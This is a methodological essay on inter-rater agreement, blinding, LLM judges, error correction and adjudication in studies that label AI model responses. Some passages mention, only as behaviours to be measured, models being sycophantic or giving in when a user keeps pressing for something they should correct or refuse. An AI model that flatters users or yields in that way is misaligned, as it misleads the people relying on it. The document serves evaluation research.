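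In practice the team has to estimate both error rates from a calibration sample of responses that people have also labelled, and that sample can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (specificity 0.968). The paper then corrects rates across 65,704 pairs, but three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. If a judge with that record flagged 6% of responses as sycophantic, the true rate could be nearly 6% or practically zero. The paper's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, but they assume that GPT-5.4's error rates stay constant across all the pairs.

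Fiedler shows how a correction can mislead when it wrongly assumes that a judge has the same error rates for both models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where an answer key gives their true accuracy. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Raw grades from the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), and the correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

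PPI++, another method that Fiedler tested, is more reliable because it starts from the human labels. Suppose people label 9% of a random sample "yes", while the judge gives that label to 12% of the same sample and 14% of the remaining responses. The judge's figures suggest that the sample understates the rate by about two points, so PPI++ adds some fraction of those two points to the 9%. The fraction shrinks towards zero as the judge's labels become less informative. On biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value. On mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the raw grades showed a clear difference, but PPI++ did not.

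The method's main drawback is that it generally needs human labels for every model in the comparison. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues that such labels should stay in the final estimate. Many teams instead discard them after using them to justify the judge. By Kim's formula, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge labels can match the precision of 200 human labels if the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones. The judge in the top row of the table would explain only about 52%, so the team would need at least 95 human labels for the same precision, however many responses the judge processed.

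### Estimating errors without an answer key

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that avoids this assumption, for combining patient histories that several doctors had taken. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2013) describes the model and applies it to crowdsourced labels.

The model has three unknowns: the true label of each item, how common each label is, and each rater's probability of giving each label when a particular label is correct. One common way to fit it starts with the majority vote as each item's provisional label. The algorithm estimates every rater's error rates against those labels, uses the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

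The model can then convert a disagreement into a probability that the behaviour is present. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 8% of responses and two raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, make their errors independently. If both say yes, the probability that the behaviour is present is 98%. If they split, it is 32%. A majority vote cannot resolve a split between two raters, and it gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. The model can also use a rater's consistent mistakes as evidence. For example, when one of Passonneau and Carpenter's annotators chose sense 1 of the verb "help", the correct answer was often sense 6.

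For the verb "add", trained annotators reached a modest alpha of 0.55. The model, fitted to 20 to 25 crowd labels per sentence, estimated that 51% of uses had the first dictionary sense, while every other method gave 61% to 64%. The correct labels for those sentences are unknown, so the difference of at least ten points shows that the choice of method matters but not which method is right. A year later, in a journal article of the same title, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) called agreement measures neither necessary nor sufficient for high-quality labels. Agreement measures are not sufficient because two raters can make the same mistake, and not necessary because a model can sometimes recover good labels from many mediocre raters.

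### Keeping the disagreement

Annotator models still assume that each response has one true label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that labels also vary because people really disagree, some judgements are subjective, and several answers can be plausible. Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) had already listed the idea of a single correct label among the myths of human annotation.

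In sycophancy research, two raters could fully understand the labelling rule and still disagree. For example, a user who has just lost a parent asks whether they did enough, and the model replies that they did everything anyone could. One rater may see an unsupported assurance and another ordinary kindness, because they differ over how much honesty the situation calls for.

Forcing one label on such a reply discards information that can change a comparison. Suppose five raters label 100 responses from each of two models. All five say yes to 20 of the first model's responses, while only three of the five say yes to 20 of the second's. All five say no to the remaining responses from both models. By majority vote, both models give in 20% of the time. The average share of yes votes is 20% for the first and 12% for the second, and readers would probably want to know that every yes label for the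 second model was contested.

Keeping disagreement means at least publishing each rater's labels, and preferably also reporting the spread of votes or how the rate varies between raters. Artstein (2017), in the handbook chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement*, recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the material as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

### A blind test of human consensus

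*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels that agree with those of trained coders are better. Three people and five LLMs labelled teachers' messages to an AI platform, using a codebook of 72 topics and purposes. A message could receive several codes, so the team measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two coders share divided by the number that either used. Human coders averaged 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the LLMs, so the LLMs were clearly worse by the usual standard of agreement with human coders.

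An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a human and an LLM where the researcher had a clear preference, they chose the human set 51.5% of the time (95% interval 47.0% to 55.9%). Results varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8% of its comparisons with humans and Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37.3%.

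On some codes, the expert disagreed with a reading that the human coders shared. The human coders agreed moderately well on when a message concerned English language skills (0.48), but the expert endorsed that code in 61% of disputed cases where an LLM had applied it and 30% where a human had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders had applied the code too narrowly. Humans did much better on other codes, such as tiered scaffolding (adapting support to students' levels), where the expert endorsed 86% of disputed human uses and 27% of disputed LLM uses.

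The results for individual codes are less certain than the overall result. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could get credit because of another code in the same set, and the median code had only 18 disputed pairs. More importantly, only one expert made the choices, and nobody measured whether a second would have made the same ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their findings show only that agreement and quality *can* diverge. One person's preferences are not enough to support their claim that LLMs would improve the coding of twelve particular codes.

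### Agreement that stays inside the group

A research team can also agree on an interpretation that nobody outside it shares. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers act as separate research groups. All the pairs received the same short definitions of three qualities of a chatbot's reply: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair wrote its own guidelines, rated replies on five-point scales and discussed differences in their ratings, aiming for an average weighted kappa of 0.7.

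Two pairs of raters had to keep relabelling the same 50 replies until they reached the agreement target, and both did. The other four pairs moved to new replies after each discussion, and none reached it. The two successful pairs may therefore have agreed partly because they remembered particular replies. Raters in these two pairs also agreed more with their partners than with the other pair, because their guidelines differed. One pair judged information content by how specific a reply was, and the other by its length and factual correctness.

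The team then gave each set of guidelines to crowd workers. The averages for the four pairs that did not repeat items were:

| Quality | Kappa, same guidelines | Kappa, different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The difference is small for appropriateness, which all the groups had understood in roughly the same way. For information content, it comes almost entirely from one group, whose workers reached 0.54. The other three average 0.23, barely above the figure for different guidelines. The humanlikeness results are firmer evidence that guidelines diverged. Kappas were low in both columns even though every worker had first reached an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a pilot task, so passing a threshold on a small batch did not predict good agreement afterwards.

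### Can a model replace one of the annotators?

If people legitimately differ, a judge doesn't need to match one official label. It could be enough for it to fit the group about as well as a person does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a procedure, which needs at least three human annotators and a sample of roughly 50 to 100 items:

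1. Leave out one annotator, and check on every item whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. Ties count for both.
2. Test whether the model's share of wins and ties exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
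3. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 responses, the model fits the others better on 8, the omitted person fits better on 14, and they tie on 78. Counting ties for both, the shares are 86% for the model and 92% for the person. The model passes comfortably against this person with an ε of 0.2 but fails with 0.1. This test therefore also has an adjustable threshold, and the choice greatly affects the result. Across ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

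Rare behaviours cause a worse problem. Suppose three raters label 200 responses and each pair produces the counts in the running example. A judge that labels every response "no" ties with the omitted rater on most responses, and the rater's share of wins and ties is only 3 points higher than the judge's. That gap is well within even the smallest recommended ε, so the judge passes against all three raters without detecting a single case. Calderon and colleagues found a similar effect in a dataset of summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time and the only model to pass on consistency had similarly lopsided scores. They propose an adjustment that gives rarer labels more weight, and anyone studying an uncommon behaviour should use it.

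In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead test whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same when an LLM replaces a person. Alpha did for film ratings, but they couldn't establish this for fact-checking labels. A stable alpha doesn't show whether the LLM makes the same kinds of mistakes as the person it replaced.

### How defenders of the gate can reply

Correcting a rate for label error requires either trusted labels or strong assumptions, and an ordinary second-rater check provides neither. If a team treats the second rater in the running example as correct, the first rater has a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.967. The corrected rate is then 9%, the same rate the first rater reported, because both raters said yes equally often.

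An annotator model can't determine the true rate from two sets of labels alone. Even if both raters have the same error rates and make their errors independently, the counts in the table perfectly fit any true rate from 5.9%, if the raters never miss a case, to 13.5%, if they never raise false alarms. A third rater usually makes a yes-or-no model solvable, but only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If the same polite, hedged replies mislead all three, the model will treat their shared mistakes as correct labels. LLM judges may be especially prone to such mistakes.

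Trusted reference labels solve this problem, but people have to produce those too. Kim's method assumes that human ratings are the gold standard for a well-defined quality, and a gate is one way to check that assumption. Fiedler comes close to recommending a gate by advising researchers to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models, but describes these figures as warning signals and sets no pass mark.

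Defenders of measuring label error can reply to those who would keep disagreement that vague rules also produce it. A team that calls every dispute "ambiguity" has no reason to improve its instructions. One group judged information content by specificity and another by length because the one-line definition left the choice open, not because their values differed. Cochran's vague rules for citations and concision had a similar effect, and publishing both graders' scores would not have made the rules clearer.

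To tell the two apart, the team can first clarify the rule without making the category cruder, then have new raters apply it to fresh responses. If disagreement falls sharply, the old rule was probably at fault. If it persists, the team can ask the raters to relabel some responses after a gap. Raters who repeat their own labels but still differ from one another probably hold different standards, while those who often change their answers may be careless or facing responses that are hard to judge. These checks take more work than computing one kappa, but without them the team can't tell what a failed gate or a published disagreement means.

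### Where the three views part

Besides needing different second raters and comparing labels at different stages, the three views part on four further points:

| Choice | Kappa gate | Correcting for error | Keeping disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic for a rare behaviour | One coefficient, fixed in advance | Sensitivity and specificity for each model | The spread of votes on each response |
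| Choice of responses | A sample that resembles the main data | Extra likely positives, drawn at known rates | Extra borderline responses |
| Number of labels | Enough to separate a pass from a fail | Enough true cases and non-cases from each model | More raters for each response |
| Undefined kappa because both raters always said no | No verdict | No estimate of sensitivity | A unanimous result, reported with its counts |

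## Who the second rater is and what they may see

Supporters of all three views need the second rater's labels to be independent of the first rater's, but they mean different things by "independent". When the check serves as a gate, the second rater must reach each label alone, though the two raters may share a rule book and a training session. Researchers who correct for error without trusted reference labels also need the raters' mistakes to be unrelated, and raters who work separately can still make related mistakes. Researchers who keep disagreement have reason to distrust the training session, because practice with feedback can teach raters to suppress the differences in judgement the study is meant to record.

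### What can leak

Blind second labelling hides the first label, the experimental condition, the hypothesis and the name of the model that responded. Raters can also learn a good deal from the first rater's written reasons, how the team drew the sample and the order of the responses.

| What the second rater learns | How it can shift labels | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| First label | Pulls doubtful cases towards it, which raises agreement | Build a new file that never contained the label |
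| First rater's or LLM judge's rationale | Supplies an argument for the label and points to one passage | Withhold it until the second labels are final |
| Experimental condition | The rater expects more of the behaviour in one condition and reads unclear replies that way | Strip it from file names and IDs, and show only the context that the rule requires |
| Model name | The model's reputation colours the reading | Delete metadata and replace self-references with a placeholder |
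| Hypothesis | The rater knows which result the team wants | Recruit someone outside the study and explain its aim afterwards |
| Sampling stratum | A rater told that half the batch are likely positives expects to say yes half the time | Mix the strata and don't reveal their sizes |
| Item order | Neighbouring responses set the standard, and raters who share an order may tire at the same point | Give each rater a separate random order |

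Most leaks are accidents. A file named "pressure_017" gives away the condition, and so does a spreadsheet in which someone has hidden the first rater's column without deleting it. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze and date the rule book before the second rater starts. Hold any questions until the end, because an answer given to one rater changes the rule for that rater only.
2. Train the second rater on practice responses that will never enter the reliability sample.
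3. Have a script, or a person who isn't labelling, write each rater a fresh file with a random ID, the response and the necessary context. Keep the key to models and conditions elsewhere.
4. Shuffle each file separately and save the random seeds.
5. Save exactly what each rater saw, and list whatever the team could not hide.

In the bachelor's thesis *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) kept coder training separate from the reliability check. Two coders practised for two sessions on transcripts from outside the reliability set, so that remembered discussions couldn't raise their agreement. They then scored 200 parliamentary speeches without seeing each other's scores.

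The last step matters because readers can't assess a claim of blinding without knowing how it was done. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (2026) reviewed 52 trials. All 18 that relied on assessors' ratings reported that the assessors were blind, but five didn't explain how the assessors were kept blind.

An LLM judge can also receive the first rater's labels indirectly. Teams often revise a judge's instructions after seeing labels they dislike. If they do this using the same responses on which they later measure agreement, they are fitting the judge to the first rater. *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era*, a university lecture (Zhao, 2026), gives a five-item example in which adding one sentence about sarcasm changed two of the model's labels and raised its matches with one of the human annotators from three to five. The sentence may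 well be a good instruction, but testing whether it helps beyond those five items requires fresh responses.

### What seeing an earlier label does

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far annotators follow labels they see first. Their preregistered experiment involved 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York and chose the themes that applied from a list of 20. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw themes suggested by GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list credited to AI, and one as highlighted options in the form.

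The workers' majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the presentation. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers endorsed was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the form highlighted those themes. The suggestions would also change an analyst's conclusions about the conversations, since the labels applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts when workers were unaided and to 19 when they saw a plain list of suggestions.

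Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Workers who saw suggestions failed the attention checks about as often as the others and took longer per excerpt, though they also had an extra question to answer. People still followed the suggestions when they were credited to AI. Showing the second rater the first label and asking them to think for themselves is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

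The experiment also shows that a model judge's score is inflated when the human raters have seen a model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which for a yes-or-no label is the same calculation as positive agreement. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

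These effects are probably larger than most behavioural studies would see, because the themes were subjective, the workers were not experts, and agreement was low to moderate even in a pilot without suggestions. Some workers may also have learned what a theme meant from good suggestions. But a much smaller effect would still spoil a check. If the second rater in the running example saw the first label and adopted it in half of the 12 disputed cases, the counts could become 15 shared yeses, 3 disagreements in each direction and 179 shared noes. Kappa would rise from 0.63 to 0.82 without any improvement in the rule, and both raters would still report a rate of 9%.

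Earlier answers can sway language models too, although the evidence is limited. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that six small open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, mostly gave higher numerical estimates after a higher starting number. Those models are far weaker than current judges, and estimating a number differs from choosing a label. Still, leaving the first label out of a judge's prompt takes no extra work.

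### Raters who know the condition

A rater who knows which condition a response came from may favour the expected result, even without seeing the first label. Medical researchers have measured this bias in trials where a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same outcome in the same patients.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) pooled 21 such trials in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, most of them subjective. Assessors who knew which patients had received the treatment exaggerated its odds ratio (how much it changed the odds of the outcome) by 36% on average. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the same result, with a 95% interval equivalent to 4% to 57%. Yet assessors who knew and assessors who didn't agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and misclassifying a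 median of 3% of the patients in a trial was enough to produce the exaggeration.

A few wrong labels can distort a comparison this much because the errors all favour the same model. Suppose a blind rater finds that two models each give in on 12 of 100 responses. An unblinded rater who expects model A to be worse adds three yeses for A and removes three for B. Only 3% of the labels have changed, but the rates are now 15% for A and 9% for B instead of equal. Kappa between the two raters is 0.86, which passes every threshold discussed so far.

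A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered outcomes measured on scales, such as the severity of symptoms. It combined 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors shifted the estimated effect by 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40), which exaggerated it by 68% (14% to 230%). The reviewers excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results. To guard against their own expectations, they judged possible confounders from copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out.

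The unblinded assessors often differed from the blinded ones in ways other than blinding. In the trial with the largest gap, which compared two wrinkle fillers, the unblinded assessors were the doctors who had treated the patients, and they inspected the faces in person. The blinded assessors looked at photographs, which could account for some of the gap.

A 2025 update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, with 66 trials and 9,451 patients, put the average exaggeration somewhat lower, at about 29%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared separate trials and found practically no average difference between those with and without blinded assessors (a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13), but it mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence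 as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. The within-trial results deserve more weight here because they hold the patients constant.

These percentages don't carry over directly to labels for model responses, because a doctor who has given a treatment hopes it works, while a hired annotator may not care which model gives in more. The analogy fits best when an author labels responses for their own paper.

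### When the response gives its condition away

Raters can infer some conditions from the response. A reply that begins by acknowledging the user's frustration suggests that the user pushed back, and a model may name itself. Raters also need to know the user's claim to apply a rule about siding with it.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models in twelve languages who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and found that the language of the question changed who got the credit. The models named Alexander Popov in 85% of answers about the radio when the question was in Russian, and in about half of them otherwise. Because the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, it was unusually hard to hide that language from a rater who could read the answers.

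The two LLM coders may also have received more information than they needed. According to the paper's methods section, the annotator worked only from the answer text, but according to the supplement, it also received the question, its language and the language associated with each claimant. With those details, a coder could work out which claimant the researchers expected a model to favour. If both coders leaned towards that claimant, their agreement would rise, so a high kappa would not rule out this bias. The effect on the main result is probably small, because checking whether an answer names Popov takes little judgement. A text search for the names could test this without any rater.

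Splitting the labelling into steps can restore some blinding. To check whether a model adopted the user's wrong answer, a rater could read only the response and record the answer it gives, and software could compare that answer with the user's claim. This works less well for subtler behaviour, such as softening a criticism to please someone, because the rater has to know what the user wanted.

If the rater has to see the condition, researchers can often still hide the hypothesis, so that the rater has no reason to favour either result. Narrower labelling rules also help. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that unblinded assessors are unlikely to bias an objective outcome such as death. A label for whether a response contains a particular name is closer to an objective outcome than a label for whether its tone is deferential.

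Teams can also test their blinding by asking raters to guess each response's condition after labelling it. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors*, a systematic review, describes a pilot trial in which assessors made such guesses, and these were associated with the patients' real groups, possibly because participants' remarks revealed the treatment. With model responses, a rater may guess "pressure" whenever the model gives in. To allow for that, the team should check whether the guesses are still better than chance among responses that received the same label.

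### A language model as the second rater

The attraction of an LLM judge is mostly scale. Guey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each label nearly all of the 75,896 responses in the study, and neither labelled answers from its own model. That left 62,096 responses, from the nine other models, with two sets of labels:

| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer named a given claimant | 98.4% | 0.95 |
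| Whether it presented one claimant as settled fact | 97.0% | 0.60 |
| Three-level scale from settled to openly disputed | 79.1% | 0.61 |

(The middle kappa is low partly because few answers presented a single claimant as settled.)

When almost every response has two labels, a team can also repeat its main analysis using only the second rater's labels, which is more informative about the conclusion than kappa is. Asking in a claimant's associated language multiplied the odds of naming that claimant by 1.80 (95% interval 1.33 to 2.43) with the main set of labels and by 1.67 (1.27 to 2.20) with Gemini's labels alone. The finding evidently doesn't depend on which of the two models did the labelling.

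To keep each judge from labelling its own model's output, the study had GPT-4o-mini label the answers of ten models in the main set and Gemini label GPT-4o-mini's. Any comparison between GPT-4o-mini and the other ten models therefore also compares two raters, one of which may be stricter. A judge from a model family outside the study would avoid this problem. Guey and colleagues tried a third annotator, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also one of the eleven models, but dropped it after about 23% of its calls returned errors.

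A model may not give the same response the same label twice, even though it doesn't tire and, if each response gets a fresh conversation, the previous one can't affect its label. Repeatability is therefore a weaker reason to use a model as second rater than it appears. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested repeatability on 40 messages from people offering emotional support, which LLM coders sorted into ten functions such as comforting or problem solving. Four passes covered the same messages, each without access to the others' labels: the main coder, a repeat by the same model, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

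| Comparison with the main coder | Matching labels out of 40 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated | 29 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 0.55 |

The difference between 29 and 32 is only three messages, too few to show that GPT-5.5 agrees with the main coder more than the main coder agrees with itself. But the main coder changed 11 of its 40 labels on a second reading, which is a real weakness. The agreement rates in Wang and colleagues' table imply 73 disagreements across the six pairs, 44 of which crossed a boundary between the three broader categories. They instead count 57, with 26 crossing a boundary, and say that most disagreements stayed within one category. They rightly say that agreement among AI coders doesn't replace validation by people.

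Zhao recommends treating the model, prompt and settings together as the measuring instrument, and logging all of them with the date and any identifier the provider gives for its current system. The same request can produce a different label even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

Shared error is a more serious objection. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected if they made their mistakes independently. Half of those shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction". The paper expresses the overlap as an effective number of judges, which depends on the number of judges k and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

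$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Nine judges therefore provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. With the same correlation, two judges would provide about as much as 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in judges that chose the better of two responses, where ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Choosing a second judge from another company is sensible, but it doesn't make the two judges' errors independent.

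A second-rater check counts a shared error as agreement. If a behaviour is present in 8% of responses and two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, their expected kappa is 0.52 when they err independently. It rises to 0.71 when their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both among responses that show the behaviour and among those that don't. The label then passes a kappa threshold of 0.60, although the judges are no more accurate.

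Models can share factual errors as well as labelling habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider. In a sycophancy study, two judges that both date the treaty to 1871 would not flag a model for agreeing with a user who gave that date. Schroeder and colleagues' data hint that models may share interpretations too. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against unaided people. The two models seem to have shared a reading of the themes that the workers didn't, and a check using only those two would have shown much higher agreement than either model had with people.

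Favouritism towards a model's own family is harder to establish. In the preprint *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) had five models extract claims about how health programmes work, and had one model from each of the same five families score every model's output. As the title indicates, the checkers had cues to the source of each output. Four of the five models scored higher with the checker from their own family.

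That raw difference can arise without favouritism, because a lenient checker gives high scores to all models, including those in its own family. The checkers' average strictness varied by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Søfteland and colleagues adjusted for this, then compared the remaining advantage with how much each checker's scores changed on a repeat. The advantage was smaller than this retest variation for Gemini, Grok and Qwen, and the result was unclear for Claude and Codex. This is fairly reassuring about a single score. But a consistent bias remains after random variation averages out over thousands of responses, so it is still worth hiding model names and avoiding checkers from a tested family.

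### What each pairing supports

| Pairing | What close agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author and outsider | The author can teach the rule to someone else | Whether the written rule is enough without the author's help |
| Two outsiders | People can apply the rule from the page | Whether it captures the behaviour that the author had in mind |
| Human and model | The model can stand in for that person on similar responses | Whether other people would give the same labels |
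| Two model families | The labels don't depend on one model's quirks | Mistakes and readings that the models share |
| One model twice | The labels are repeatable | Whether they follow the rule at all |

Liu's thesis contains two of these pairings. The lead author and a trained collaborator reached an AC1 of 0.78 on how well speakers justified their claims, 0.94 on respect for groups and 0.48 on engagement with counterarguments. The lead author and a panel of four LLMs reached 0.74, 0.89 and 0.48. Liu had decided that the panel could substitute for a human coder if the confidence interval for the difference in agreement stayed within ±0.10, and it did on all three measures.

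On counterarguments, though, this means only that the panel matched the author about as poorly as the collaborator did. Liu attributes the low agreement to the codebook's wording, which seems plausible when people and models do equally badly. The panel was also compared only with the author, who designed the scheme, so the comparison can't show whether the panel would agree as well with two outsiders.

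For a study with thousands of responses and a limited budget, it makes sense to have a model from an untested family relabel everything and two outsiders label a smaller sample. The model's labels show whether the main comparison still holds with a different rater, and the outsiders' labels can reveal mistakes that the models share. A team using a gate should apply it to the outsiders' agreement with each other.

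## Agreement computed before adjudication

After two raters label the same responses separately, they usually have to settle their differences, because most analyses need one label per response. Kappa has to be computed from the original labels, because after adjudication it mostly shows how many disputes the team has settled.

In the running example, the raters disagree on 12 of the 200 responses. Suppose they talk over six of these before anyone computes kappa, and settle on yes for three and no for three. If the six remaining disputes split evenly between the raters, the table becomes:

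| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| **First rater: no** | 3 | 179 | 182 |
| **Total** | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Raw agreement rises from 0.94 to 194/200 = 0.97. The totals haven't moved, so chance agreement is still 0.8362:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.8362}{1 - 0.8362} = \frac{0.1338}{0.1638} \approx 0.82$$

Kappa has risen from 0.63 to 0.82 even though neither rater applied the rule any better, just as it did when the second rater copied half of the disputed labels. The label now passes a threshold of 0.80.

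As long as the totals stay the same, settling a fraction f of the disputes closes that same fraction of the gap between kappa and 1:

$$\kappa_{\text{after}} = 1 - (1 - f)(1 - \kappa_{\text{before}})$$

Two raters with an initial kappa of 0.30 could report 0.83 after resolving three-quarters of their disagreements. If they resolve all of them, kappa will be 1 whatever its initial value.

The original disagreements matter even when a study analyses the settled labels, because the second rater usually relabels only a sample. If 200 of 5,000 responses get a second label, the other 4,800 keep the first rater's label without adjudication, so the original kappa is the one that applies to them. Even when every response has two labels, the original kappa doesn't measure the reliability of the settled labels. To measure that, a second team would have to label and adjudicate the same responses independently.

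*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) reports agreement both before and after adjudication. The study tested 60 models in scripted conversations in which a user keeps pressing for something the model should correct or refuse. Three people labelled 50 of the transcripts, using 17 codes for how the models held out or gave in, such as warning the user. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 on their original labels and 0.79 after Parikh had ruled on the disputes. Parikh says the second figure largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings.

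The order also changed whether the LLM coders passed Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test. Four of the six passed against the original human labels, but none passed against the settled labels, because each omitted person's labels were now much closer to the other two people's and harder for a model to match.

### Freeze, compute, adjudicate

The work should go in this order:

1. Each rater labels alone and hands in a complete file. Raters can fix slips, such as a skipped row, up to this point.
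2. The team makes both files read-only and records a hash of each. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one label changes the string. Posting the hashes on a public registry gives them a date.
3. Someone runs the agreement script on the frozen files and saves the output before anyone discusses a disputed response.
4. The team adjudicates, working from a copy.
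5. The team stores the final label in a new column beside the originals, never over them.

Readers can use the hashes to confirm that the files haven't changed since that date, but not that the raters worked separately beforehand, so blinding is still necessary.

Some teams already work roughly this way. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), the team saved its agreement figures before an author who had done none of the coding ruled on the disputes. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before adjudication, two authors agreed on 90 of 117 judgements (76.9%) about how test answers might reach the models under test. A mechanical rule then turned the settled judgements into final ratings, so anyone with the data file can see which ratings would change if they rejected one of the 27 rulings.

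Mistakes will still turn up later. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of studies that swap parts of AI agents, records corrections in a separate ledger and applies them to the descriptive tables but not to the original outputs or agreement figures. One round of adjudication changed at least one field in 148 studies, so overwriting the originals would have destroyed a lot of evidence.

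If the disputes show that the raters read the rule differently, the team may want to clarify it and label again. The team then needs to freeze a second pair of files and report both rounds. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the author and a colleague agreed on whether an AI agent had complied with company policy in only 65.0% of 120 simulated customer-service conversations. Following a procedure declared in advance, they met once and decided to judge compliance by the final outcome, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected. They then relabelled policy compliance separately.

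Raw agreement rose nine points to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.31. Both annotators now used "compliant" more often, which on the reported figures raised chance agreement from roughly 0.50 to 0.63. Reported without kappa, the rise in raw agreement would have looked like a success. The annotators then settled 80 disputed labels in 62 conversations, keeping the original labels and recording a reason for each ruling.

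### What to keep for each response

A usable pre-adjudication record has one row per response. The team adds the last three fields in the table below after the freeze.

| Field | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Response identifier | Find the response and relabel it |
| Prompt cluster | Recompute the interval, allowing for responses that share a prompt |
| Stratum | Compute agreement separately for, say, likely positives and likely negatives |
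| Sampling weight | Estimate agreement for all the responses, beyond the relabelled sample |
| Each rater's label | Recompute kappa or any other coefficient, and see who said yes in each dispute |
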